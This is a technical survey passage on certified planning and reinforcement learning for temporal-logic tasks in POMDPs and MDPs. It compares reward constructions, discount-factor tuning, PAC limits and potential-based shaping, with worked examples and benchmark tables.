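Zhou and colleagues compare their method with two others on a small POMDP with states s₀ to s₈ and the actions left, right and down. The agent must visit s₃ or s₈ infinitely often and never enter s₂ or s₇. The offline search finds a single winning support, {s₈}.

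The planner takes the agent right to s₁, down to s₃, down to s₆, left to s₅, and down again. The agent is then in s₈ with probability 0.8 and in the forbidden state s₇ with probability 0.2, and it cannot tell which. It commits to {s₈}, and if it is in s₈, the stored policy keeps it there. The certified bound is 0.8.

One of the other methods, from *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020), gives a reward of 1 for reaching any state in an accepting end component of the fully observed model. This is optimistic because it assumes the agent will be able to see its state afterwards. In the toy example, s₃ is in such a component, so the method reports a satisfaction probability of 1 and stops planning there, although the agent's true satisfaction probability is 0.

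The agent fails after it receives the reward. The solver represents its policy as a set of vectors. Each vector has one number per state and is attached to an action, and the agent plays the action whose vector has the highest average under its belief. Because the solver treats s₃ as the end of the task, it computes no vectors for the beliefs that follow. The vectors it does compute are attached only to the actions right and down, but the agent needs to go left at s₆. The sound policy also passes through s₃, but it continues to s₈.

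The other baseline is a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step it chooses an action based on the current node and observation, then moves to a node. A deterministic controller with only one node has no memory, so it always chooses the same action for the same observation. In the toy example, states s₀ and s₁ produce the same observation. At s₀, going left makes no progress and going down violates the formula, so the controller has to go right. It must then also go right at s₁, where that makes no progress, so no deterministic controller with one node can succeed with positive probability.

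This is a weak baseline. A one-node controller that chose right 99 per cent of the time and down otherwise would get from s₀ to s₃ with probability 0.99, though it might fail later. The agent's position is certain until the last step of the planned route, so a deterministic controller with seven nodes could make the five moves in order and then alternate right and down, as the stored policy does. It would also achieve 0.8.

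Zhou and colleagues object that no algorithm can determine how much memory a task needs. Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, also point out that optimal policies generally need infinite memory. But a suboptimal controller can still provide a useful lower bound, and recent methods find much better controllers than the baseline does. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent neural network, extract a finite-state controller that imitates it, and compute the controller's exact value with the model checker Storm. Their method outperformed the leading solvers on problems with large state spaces. It handles reach tasks whose targets the agent can recognise, so it would need an extension for recur tasks with hidden progress.

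### What the optimistic reward does establish

Bouton and colleagues state a theorem that, for any LTL formula and any belief, the optimal value under their reward equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Their proof sketch reuses the argument for fully observed MDPs, but the toy example shows that reaching an accepting end component is not enough in a POMDP.

Part of the argument still holds when the agent cannot see its state, because successful runs still end in accepting end components. If the reward covers all these components, such runs collect it, so the optimal value is an upper bound on the best satisfaction probability. Bouton and colleagues use SARSOP, a solver that reports both an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. With such a reward, SARSOP's upper bound also holds for the best satisfaction probability, but its lower bound applies only to the probability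 of reaching the rewarded states. Running both methods on the toy example would show that the best satisfaction probability is between 0.8 and 1.

Bouton and colleagues' experiments could not have exposed the problem, because they included no recur task. The agents had to reach something, avoid something or both, as in "eventually pick up a good rock, eventually reach the exit and never pick up a bad rock". Once an agent succeeds at a reach task, it has nothing left to do, so it cannot make a mistake afterwards. Bouton and colleagues simulated one policy for 10,000 episodes in a grid world, and its success rate of about 0.90 agreed with SARSOP's lower bound.

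Bouton and colleagues' method is also precise for such tasks. On a rock-collecting problem with 12,545 states, it took 87 seconds to find a policy for the three-part task with a lower bound of 0.979, less than 0.001 below the upper bound. A drone surveillance problem with only 2,402 states ran for three and a half hours and exhausted the memory before reaching the desired precision, because the drone had to keep track of many possible positions of a ground agent. They mention online planners as an alternative, but without convergence guarantees.

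### The benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also tested their planner on three families of standard problems, without comparing it to any other method. In Hallway, a robot moves through an office with an unreliable wall sensor and does not know its position. In Rock Sample, the robot must find out which of two rocks is good. In Grid, the robot can move left, right or down past traps, and each move fails with probability 0.2. The planner ran 30,000 simulations per real step to a depth of 200, or 250 for the largest grid, on a single processor thread.

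| Model | Task | Product states | Building the reward (s) | Planning (s) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 1 | ◇A ∧ □¬B | 180 | 0.015 | 75.0 | 0.254 |
| Hallway 1 | ◇□C | 180 | 0.020 | 52.8 | 0.707 |
| Hallway 2 | ◇A ∧ □¬B | 276 | 0.547 | 64.4 | 0.247 |
| Hallway 2 | ◇□C | 276 | 0.743 | 44.6 | 0.464 |
| Rock Sample 4 | ◇(good ∧ ◇exit) ∧ □¬bad | 1,024 | 42.2 | 79.1 | 0.453 |
| Rock Sample 4 | ◇□good | 768 | 0.078 | 91.8 | 0.469 |
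| Rock Sample 5 | ◇(good ∧ ◇exit) ∧ □¬bad | 1,600 | 58.2 | 121.3 | 0.326 |
| Rock Sample 5 | ◇□good | 1,200 | 0.114 | 120.3 | 0.455 |
| Rock Sample 7 | ◇(good ∧ ◇exit) ∧ □¬bad | 3,136 | 105.5 | 129.3 | 0.180 |
| Rock Sample 7 | ◇□good | 2,352 | 0.210 | 160.3 | 0.003 |
| Grid 10 | ◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 300 | 0.892 | 29.4 | 0.689 |
| Grid 10 | □(goal2 → ◇goal1) ∧ □¬trap | 300 | 0.895 | 0.2 | 1.000 |
| Grid 10 | □◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 200 | 0.024 | 24.5 | 0.726 |
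| Grid 50 | ◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 7,500 | 11.0 | 82.2 | 0.334 |
| Grid 50 | □(goal2 → ◇goal1) ∧ □¬trap | 7,500 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 1.000 |
| Grid 50 | □◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 5,000 | 1.8 | 68.0 | 0.530 |
| Grid 100 | ◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 30,000 | 81.4 | 99.4 | 0.272 |
| Grid 100 | □(goal2 → ◇goal1) ∧ □¬trap | 30,000 | 82.3 | 0.2 | 1.000 |
| Grid 100 | □◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 20,000 | 30.6 | 107.4 | 0.308 |
| Grid 120 | ◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 43,200 | 191.4 | 182.7 | 0.000 |
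| Grid 120 | □(goal2 → ◇goal1) ∧ □¬trap | 43,200 | 188.3 | 0.3 | 1.000 |
| Grid 120 | □◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap | 28,800 | 66.3 | 183.5 | 0.058 |

The offline part scales well. Building the reward takes just over three minutes even for 43,200 product states. The time depends heavily on the task. In Rock Sample 7, it is 105 seconds for one formula and 0.2 seconds for the other. Zhou and colleagues explain that in tasks like ◇□good, the accepting end components cover only a small part of the model, so few supports remain to search.

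The planner does much less well on large models, as two of the grid tasks show most clearly. Any run that visits goal1 infinitely often without entering a trap also visits it at least once, so the best probability for ◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap cannot be lower than the best for □◇goal1 ∧ □¬trap. Yet the reported probability for the first, easier task is lower at all four grid sizes. On Grid 50, the policy for the harder task would satisfy the easier one with probability at least 0.530, but the planner found only 0.334 when given the easier task. If the reported figures are accurate, the search fell short of the best probability by at least 0.196. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the automata, which have three states for the easier formula and two for the harder one. The larger product needs more simulations and a deeper search.

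Sparse rewards probably make this worse. *POrTAL* (2025) describes how POMCP slows down when the only reward comes at the goal, because few rollouts receive it. On a grid, a rollout that picks each of the three moves equally often moves down about 0.27 rows per step, or 67 rows in 250 steps. If the goal is 100 rows below the start, hardly any random rollouts will reach it, and the averages can't guide the search. The drop on ◇□good from 0.455 in Rock Sample 5 to 0.003 in Rock Sample 7 also looks like a failure of the search, since a larger grid does not make the rocks worse.

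It is hard to tell whether the other low scores come from a weak search or a difficult task. Bouton and colleagues also test a 4-by-4 rock problem, whose 65 states are consistent with two rocks and an exit. Their lower bound for the three-part task is 0.744, close to the 0.75 chance that at least one of two rocks is good if each is good with probability ½. Zhou and colleagues report 0.453 for a similar task on a grid of the same size. The two models differ in their sensors and other details, so the gap is only suggestive of a weak search. An upper bound from the optimistic reward would have shown how much room for improvement each benchmark leaves.

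The perfect scores are little evidence of how well the planner works. On the task □(goal2 → ◇goal1) ∧ □¬trap, planning takes about a quarter of a second at every grid size, which suggests that the initial support is already winning, so each simulation ends at once and the offline search has already solved the task.

### Which of these numbers are certified

The supports are exact, so the planner does not treat a rare state as impossible, but the probabilities in the table are estimates. In the toy run, 792 of 1,000 particles were in s₈ when the agent committed, giving an estimate of 0.792 for a true value of 0.8. With 1,000 particles, the standard error is about 0.013, so the estimate could easily have been 0.81, which would have overstated the bound.

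The search itself adds a second error to the planner's averages. In the toy run, the average for the chosen action rose from 0.766 at the first step to 0.797 at the last, although its true value was 0.8 throughout. The averages at early steps are too low because they include simulations that tried bad actions at later steps. Zhou and colleagues do not report error margins or the number of runs behind each benchmark figure.

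The agent could remove the particle error when it commits by computing its belief exactly. The experiments use a known model, so Bayes' rule gives the exact belief along the real history, and even on the largest grid each update takes at most one pass over 173,580 transitions. The agent would then know the exact probability of the support it commits to, which is a valid lower bound on its chance of success from then on.

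A guarantee before the run starts takes more computation, because it has to average over everything the agent might observe. One way to get it is to run the planner many times with fixed settings, record the exact belief probability at each commitment, count runs without a commitment as zero, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average. If the planning time in the table covers one run, 10,000 runs on Hallway 1 would take almost nine days on a single thread.

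All of this assumes that the set of winning supports is correct. The benchmark rewards come from the offline algorithm whose test for entirely accepting supports is unsound. This flaw does not affect the toy result, because {s₈} contains only one state. For the benchmarks, a model checker could confirm the stored policies.

### From planning to learning, and later work

The agent in these experiments plans with a given model instead of learning one. Zhou and colleagues leave a model-free reinforcement learning version to future work. That version could replace the simulator with experience, but it would still need to know which transitions and observations are possible to track supports exactly.

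*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) had already used winning supports in online planning for reach-avoid tasks, but to restrict the planner's actions rather than to reward it.

The closest later work, *REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), moves away from certified supports. It plans for temporal-logic tasks in POMDPs with continuous states and observations, where listing all supports is impossible. During the search, it looks for beliefs that are concentrated around one state and that the latest observation has made much more informative. It turns these beliefs into the states of a small automaton, computes a policy on the automaton's product with the specification, and uses that policy to guide the tree search. In patrolling and navigation tests, it improved the main performance measures by 17 to 47 per cent over the best existing methods.

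Chen and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee. They prove that, with enough particles, a belief that passes their test is concentrated with high probability, but they do not derive how many particles this takes. Even a concentrated belief can assign a small probability to a state from which the agent cannot succeed. Under stated assumptions, users can rely on their error bounds to decide when to trust the automaton's guidance.

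## Rewards that use the automaton but no offline verification

The offline search needs a list of all possible transitions, which a designer may not have. The agent can still run the automaton alongside the simulator and see which product states are accepting, so the designer can replace the entry reward with a reward for visiting those states. Bozkurt and colleagues take this approach in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, where they assume that the learner does not know which transitions have positive probability.

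### A reward for every accepting visit

In the seven-state example from the offline search, the task is □◇g ∧ □¬h and the accepting states are s2 and s4. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each visit to either of them. Action b leads to s2 at the first step and then to a dead end, so its discounted return is γ. After action a, the agent reaches s5 with probability 0.8, waits there for a while, and then alternates between s1 and s4 if it always plays c. The expected return is

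0.8γ · [0.5γ / (1 − 0.5γ)] · [γ / (1 − γ²)],

where the first bracket accounts for the wait at s5 and the second for the repeated visits to s4.

At a discount factor of γ = 0.6, action b scores 0.6 and action a scores 0.193, so the learner chooses b, which never satisfies the formula. At γ = 0.9, b scores 0.9 and a scores 2.79, so the learner chooses a. The choice switches at about γ = 0.78, a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

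Raising the discount factor γ does not always help, because the reward depends on how often the agent visits accepting states, while the formula requires only that the visits never stop. Hahn and colleagues give an example with four grid cells in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. On the safe route, the agent visits an accepting state at every second step forever. The risky route leads with probability p to a cell where the agent can collect a reward at every step, and otherwise to failure. The long-run average reward is ½ on the safe route and p on the risky one, so if p is above ½, the risky route has the higher discounted return for every γ close enough to one.

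### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues solve this by giving each accepting transition a small chance of ending the run successfully. They choose a number ζ between 0 and 1 and add a new state t to the product. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent receives 1 if it reaches t and 0 if it never does. If states rather than transitions are accepting, the same chance can apply each time the agent leaves an accepting state.

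A run that keeps returning to accepting states reaches t with probability one, because the probability of failing to reach t in k visits is ζᵏ. More frequent visits only make the run reach t sooner and earn no extra reward. A run that visits accepting states only finitely often may also reach t, but this becomes unlikely as ζ approaches 1.

The value of a policy π follows from counting visits. Let K be the number of times a run would visit accepting states if nothing ended it early. Given K, the agent reaches t with probability 1 − ζᴷ, which is 1 if K is infinite. Therefore

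V_ζ(π) = E^π[1 − ζᴷ] = Pr^π(□◇B) + E^π[1 − ζᴷ; K < ∞].

The last term is the reward collected by failing runs. It is never negative, so V_ζ(π) ≥ Pr^π(□◇B) for every policy and every ζ. The value is an upper bound on the probability of the Büchi objective, whereas the entry reward gives a lower bound. (If the automaton has jumps, a badly timed jump can again make the Büchi objective less likely than the formula, and then V_ζ need not be an upper bound for the formula.)

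The table compares three policies in the seven-state example. "Two discounts" is the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, described below, using their experimental settings.

| Measure | a, then always c | a, then always d | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability of the policy itself | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward per visit, γ = 0.6 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 0.600 |
| Reward per visit, γ = 0.9 | 2.790 | 1.761 | 0.900 |
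| Random ending, ζ = 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.712 | 0.900 |
| Random ending, ζ = 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.379 | 0.100 |
| Random ending, ζ = 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| Two discounts | 0.799 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| Entry reward | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |

The policy that plays d visits s4 nine times on average after reaching s1, then ends in the hazard. With ζ = 0.9, it receives 0.379 for those visits, although it satisfies the formula with probability zero. The entry reward gives the same policy 0.8 because it relies on the switch to the stored policy. With a random ending there is no stored policy, so the learner has to learn that d is bad. The reward encourages this, since c scores higher than d for every ζ.

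In principle, a user could turn the upper bound into a lower one by subtracting the reward of the failing runs. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ), this reward is at most (1 − ζ) · E^π[K; K < ∞]. Hahn and colleagues prove a similar bound for memoryless policies. But the expected number of visits on failing runs depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

A value of exactly 1 needs no such correction, because it is possible only if K is infinite with probability one, which means the policy satisfies the Büchi objective with probability one. If such a policy exists, maximising V_ζ finds one for any ζ. But an estimate close to 1 does not guarantee satisfaction with probability one. With ζ = 0.5, a policy that visits accepting states twenty times and then never again has a value above 0.999999.

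### How close to one ζ has to be

If no policy succeeds with certainty, ζ must be large enough for the best policy to have the highest value. In the seven-state example, b has the value 1 − ζ and the best policy has 0.8, so any ζ above 0.2 works. Hahn and colleagues prove that, in general, every ζ with (1 − ζ) · f < δ is large enough. Here δ is the difference in success probability between the best memoryless policy and the best suboptimal one, and f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final set of states.

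The number f can be very large. Suppose that b led instead to a room where g holds at every step, but where the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a pit at each step. The agent would visit the room's accepting state about a million times on average before failing. At ζ = 0.9999, action b would have a value of about 0.99, well above the 0.8 for a, even though b still fails with probability one. The learner would choose correctly only if ζ were above about 0.999996. The entry reward for b would be 0 without any tuning, because the graph search shows that the agent cannot stay in the room forever.

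A value of ζ very close to one has a drawback in training. Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of ζ on a model with two long chains. One has accepting transitions along the way but ends in a region without any, and the other has them only in the region at its end. For each ζ, they ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five experiments. When ζ was small, the learner gave both chains the same value, so their tool chose between them at random and the satisfaction probability was 0.5. At larger ζ, the probability jumped to 1.

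This happened even though the correct chain has the higher exact value for every ζ. The difference was too small for the learner to detect. The estimate for the wrong chain reached its true satisfaction probability of zero only at ζ = 0.9999. But at that setting, an 80-step episode ends in t with probability at most 0.8 per cent even under the best policy, so the learner rarely receives a reward.

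Hahn and colleagues also tried the method on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states. The learned maximum probabilities matched a model checker's in every case. But in 19 of the models the maximum probability is 1, so in theory any ζ works. The results show that Q-learning can handle the construction, but they give much less evidence about how to choose ζ when success is uncertain.

### Two discount factors

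Without a discount, Q-learning has the same problem with loops as the equations for the entry probability. If the estimate at s3 starts at 1, it stays at 1, and b looks like a perfect choice. Bozkurt and colleagues give this problem as their reason for discounting instead of ending runs at random.

They use two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others. The reward is 1 − γ_B in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. If Dᵢ is the number of non-accepting steps before the i-th accepting visit, a run with K such visits has the return

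G = (1 − γ_B) · Σᵢ γ_B^(i−1) · γ^(Dᵢ), for i from 1 to K.

Without the second discount (γ = 1), the sum is 1 − γ_B^K, which is the value from the random ending with ζ = γ_B. The second discount gives the learning problem a unique solution, but it also reduces the sum for every run that spends time in non-accepting states.

That loss has to be small compared with the reward. Suppose the agent is in an accepting state and returns to one after every n non-accepting steps. Its return is

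(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γⁿ),

which is close to 1 only if n(1 − γ) is much smaller than 1 − γ_B. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore require that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tend to zero as γ approaches 1. One way to meet the condition is to set 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ). Under this condition, they prove that the value of every memoryless policy converges to its probability of satisfying the Büchi objective.

Before the limit, the value is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the satisfaction probability. Failing runs still collect rewards, which pushes the value up, and discounting reduces the rewards of successful runs, which pushes it down. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the best policy in the example has a value of 0.799, below its true probability of 0.8, while b has a value of 0.010, above its true probability of zero.

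These settings can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy returns to a charger every thousand steps with certainty, and another stays in an accepting state with probability 0.6 and fails otherwise. The first has a value of about 0.50 and the second has 0.60, so the learner would choose the second and give up 0.4 in satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a large enough γ prevents such mistakes, but their proof requires the error in every value to be less than half the smallest gap between two different satisfaction probabilities. A learner in an unknown environment cannot check this condition.

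Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on two grid worlds in which the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. In the first, the robot had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell and avoid unsafe ones. The product had 80 states, and training took 100,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each. The robot learned to take a longer route that succeeds with probability one over a short route with a 20 per cent risk. For two cells where the true probability is 0.8, the estimates were 0.79 and 0.81. They attribute the errors to random variation in returns.

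In the second, more complicated task, a robot had to move between its charger and a baby, tell an adult if the baby woke up, and stay out of a danger zone. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. The method again learned a policy in 100,000 episodes, this time with 1,000 steps each.

### Counting accepting visits

In both methods, accepting states that the agent can visit only a few times distract the learner. Shao and Kwiatkowska reduce this distraction by adding a counter to the product. It starts at 0 and increases by one at each accepting visit, up to a maximum K, which is now a number the designer chooses. A visit at count n earns a reward Rₙ between 0 and an upper limit U. The discount is 1 − Rₙ at that visit and γ at all other steps. In their experiments, Rₙ = U · n/K, so the first few visits earn little. With K = 0 and a constant reward U = 1 − γ_B, the method becomes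 the one with two discount factors.

Their motivating example is a grid in which a row of accepting cells leads to a dead end. To succeed, the agent must go the other way, through a gate that opens at random. An agent that receives the full reward from the first visit tends to learn the dead-end route first. The counter makes that route worth much less, since a run there never reaches a high count.

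The counter would make the learning problem larger if the agent stored a separate estimate for every count. Shao and Kwiatkowska avoid this by storing one estimate for each pair of world state and automaton state, because the best action does not depend on the count. Since the automaton is known, the program can also work out after each real step what would have happened from every other automaton state, and it updates those estimates too.

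Unlike the other two methods, theirs comes with explicit formulas for the parameters. Let C be the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run settles into its final set of states, M the expected number of non-accepting steps before a successful run settles, and N the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. It is then enough to choose

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + M),

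and upper bounds on C, M and N can replace the exact numbers. In the gate example, C and M are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

For a general MDP with |S| states and smallest positive transition probability p_min, Shao and Kwiatkowska state that C and M are at most |S|/p_min and N is at most |S|. The bound on C is too small in some cases. For example, suppose an agent moves along a chain of ten states, of which only the first is accepting. From each state, it moves on or returns to the first state with equal probability, and moving on from the tenth leads to a trap. The agent must move on ten times in a row to reach the trap, so it visits the first state 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times on average.

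Suppose a start state offers a choice between this chain and a gamble that leads to permanent success with probability ½ and to the trap otherwise. With 13 states and p_min = ½, the stated bound for C is 26, which gives U = 1/26 and γ = 1 − 1/364. With a constant reward of U, the chain has a value of about 0.92 and the gamble ½, so the learner would prefer the chain even though it fails with probability one. The theorem still holds that suitable parameters exist, but a safe general bound on C has to grow exponentially with the number of states, roughly as |S|/p_min^|S|. U and 1 − γ would then be so small that learning would be extremely slow.

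### How fast the methods learn

Shao and Kwiatkowska compared their method with those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. and an earlier one by Hasanbeig et al. They repeated each experiment 100 times and judged the learned policies by their probability of satisfying the specification, which they computed by model checking.

On an 8-by-8 frozen lake, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. It has to keep returning to one of two camps forever without falling into a hole. The versions that update all automaton states after each step found the optimal policy after about 150,000 training steps. The three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.

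The largest test was an office with icy patches, where the agent could either patrol a corridor, or write letters and then patrol between the tea room and its desk. The table gives the times for Shao and Kwiatkowska's three versions. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes constant speed.

| Version | Time for 6 million steps (s) | Time until convergence (s) | Steps until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
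| Counter only | 170.9 | 96.8 | 3.4 million |
| Updates for all automaton states only | 206.3 | 70.2 | 2.0 million |
| Both | 236.1 | 27.5 | 0.7 million |

The extra updates slow each step but reduce total training time. In the same office example, the method of Hahn and colleagues needed the most training steps. In the gate example, the earlier method of Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge to the optimal policy, which Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute to its lack of an optimality guarantee.

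They also varied the parameters in the gate example. A reward limit of U = 0.5 was too high for the agent to learn the optimal policy, but lowering U from 0.1 to 0.01 did no harm. This suggests that a low U can work even when the exact threshold is unknown, at least in a small environment. In a later thesis, Shao still lists unclear parameter choices and slow learning as the main practical obstacles for earlier methods with optimality guarantees.

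In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) extend automaton-based rewards to continuous states and actions. They use an automaton with several accepting sets, all of which a run must visit infinitely often, because such automata can be smaller. One option they suggest is to discount only at steps that earn a reward, so that a long wait does not reduce the value of later rewards. "Certified" in their title means that, under stated assumptions, the algorithm finds a policy with the highest possible satisfaction probability, not that it gives a lower bound for the policy training has produced so far.

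The theorems for the other methods also concern a policy that maximises the reward exactly, with parameters beyond an unknown threshold. After finite training, a user of any of these methods still needs to check the policy separately.

### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

With a PAC guarantee, a user would know in advance how much training is enough. Under Alur and colleagues' definition, an algorithm has this guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy more than ε below the optimum at most N times. N may depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the formula, ε and δ, but not on the transition probabilities.

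Efficient algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that none exist for temporal-logic tasks unless the formula is finitary, and Alur and colleagues independently proved the same for reach and avoid tasks.

This also means that no one can calculate discount factors from the size of the problem alone that make every nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward nearly optimal for the temporal-logic formula. Otherwise, an algorithm with the guarantee for discounted rewards would also provide it for temporal-logic tasks, which is impossible. Shao and Kwiatkowska's formulas do not contradict this, since they require p_min or similar knowledge about the environment.

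A lower bound for a particular policy requires less than a guarantee of near-optimality, because it doesn't compare the policy with the best one. In the background section's two small worlds, which differ only in which action leads to the goal, an agent that has seen no rare transition can correctly report a lower bound of zero. It would be wrong only if it claimed its policy was nearly optimal.

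### Optimal policies from some stage on

The impossibility result does not rule out algorithms that eventually find the best policy but give no guarantee of when. Alur and colleagues had left open whether long-run average rewards could preserve optimality for every LTL formula if the reward could depend on the states of the particular MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a translation from LTL to such rewards that preserves optimality. The learner then solves a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach one. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, this was the first method whose policies provably converge to the best satisfaction probability for all LTL formulas, but it had no implementation.

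Palasamudram and colleagues' staged method, introduced in the background section, applies directly to reach tasks. It guarantees that the policies are exactly optimal from some stage on. Ordinary convergence is a weaker guarantee because it would allow the policies to be slightly suboptimal forever. The method assumes a finite MDP with known states and actions and a simulator that can return to the starting state. It builds a model by counting transitions. Stage k assumes that the smallest transition probability is p_k = 2⁻ᵏ and proceeds as follows.

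1. Simulate many runs. At each step, take a random action with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise an action that looked best at the previous stage.
2. Stop a run when it reaches the target or seems to be stuck in an end component. To be reasonably sure that a component has no exit, the algorithm must have tried each of its permitted actions at least ln δ_C / ln(1 − p_k) times, where δ_C is the accepted risk of error. At stage 4 with a 1 per cent risk, this is 72 times.
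3. Merge each end component into a single state. Otherwise, states that lead only to each other could keep an upper bound of 1 forever, much like s3 in undiscounted Q-learning.
4. Compute lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching the target. The lower bound is the cautious estimate described earlier. The upper bound uses the same reduced frequencies but counts the removed probability as success.
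5. Output a policy that takes actions with the highest upper bounds, with a separate rule for finding the best way out of each end component.

The guarantee takes effect once p_k is below the true smallest probability and the error tolerance, also 2⁻ᵏ, is below the gap between the best policy and the next best. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on this gap:

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|),

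where D measures the size of the denominators when all transition probabilities are written as fractions. For the seven-state example, with four actions and D = 10, this is about 10⁻⁷⁷, which the tolerance reaches only at stage 256. The actual gap at the start is 0.8, so the tolerance is small enough from the first stage.

The number of runs in the proof is just as pessimistic, because it relies on a lower bound of (μ·p_k/|A|)^|S| for the chance that a single run contains the rarest transition. In the example, this bound is about 2 in 10²⁰ at stage 4 with μ = 0.1. Palasamudram and colleagues' implementation therefore departs from the theory in some places to run faster.

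The experiments used nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours on one processor core. The satisfaction probability of the learned policies settled at a median of stage 2, but the bounds took much longer. On a model of dining philosophers, where the best probability is 1, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds only began to approach each other around stage 16. Stopping between those stages would give an optimal policy without a tight certificate.

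Palasamudram and colleagues extend the result from reach tasks to all LTL formulas by using the almost-sure winning region as the target. If the graph of possible transitions is known, the offline search finds this region before learning starts. Otherwise, the agent can recompute the region from the transitions it has seen so far. If the agent keeps trying every action in every reachable state, it will, with probability one, eventually see every possible transition between those states, and the computed region will be correct from then on. But the agent cannot tell when this has happened, because a transition it has never seen may be impossible or just very rare.

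## Shaping that speeds up learning, and shields that block actions

The entry reward comes at most once per episode, and an untrained agent may go through thousands of episodes without earning it. Designers can shorten the search with reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way, or with a shield, which blocks actions that verification has marked unacceptable. A shield can guarantee that the agent satisfies an avoid task from the first step of training, while shaping usually guarantees nothing about the trained policy.

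### Potential-based shaping

In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives promising states a higher number. For each step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives a bonus for a step towards a promising state and a penalty of about the same size for a step back. It therefore cannot gain overall by moving in circles, as the bicycle-riding agent in the background section did.

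Jiang and colleagues trace the method to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms tends to zero, so every run that starts in s₀ receives the same total of −Φ(s₀). For every policy, then,

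shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀),

and the shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the original reward does.

If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish by itself, so the designer has to set the final potential to zero. Suppose γ = 1, Φ is 0 at the start and 0.9 just outside the winning region, and a time limit ends the episode. An agent that waits outside the region until time runs out keeps 0.9, while an agent that tries to enter and succeeds with probability 0.8 expects only 0.8. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that does not change over time. Many current systems revise their shaping rewards during training.

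The equation also shows why shaping alone doesn't certify a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to the winning region, and the agent starts five steps away. Every policy's shaped return is 5 higher than its original return, so a policy that never reaches the region gets 5 instead of 0. Adding Φ(s₀) back gives the original return, which is a lower bound only if the original reward was sound.

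An unfinished run can be even more misleading. In the seven-state example, a designer might give s2 a potential of 0.9 because g holds there, and give s0 and s3 a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent that takes action b gains 0.891 at the first step and loses it at the second, when it moves to the dead end. A simulation that stops after one step therefore gives 0.891 for a policy that is certain to fail.

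The theorem about optimal policies does not apply to a half-trained policy. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that in Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with higher estimates for promising states. Good initial estimates can save a lot of training, but they don't guarantee a minimum policy quality at any given moment.

### A winning region as advice

A good potential is hard to write by hand, so Jiang and colleagues derive one from a formula. They consider safety formulas, such as "always stay in the kitchen", which a finite run can refute but not confirm. Their algorithm searches the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton for the almost-sure winning region, which here is a set of state–action pairs that let the agent avoid a violation forever. A state can lie outside this region before any violation has occurred. For example, if the task is to keep a human in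 view, the human may still be visible but about to enter a room where the robot would lose sight of them.

The potential Φ(s, a) is a constant C for pairs in the region and any lower number for the others. For the cleaning robot, C is 1, and the potential outside the region is the negative of the distance to it.

The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so the shaping reward has no discount. The shaping reward is Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the best action in s′. Over n steps, the optimal policy's shaping rewards add up to Φ(sₙ, aₙ) − Φ(s₀, a₀). This sum divided by n tends to zero as n grows, so shaping doesn't change the optimal policy's average reward.

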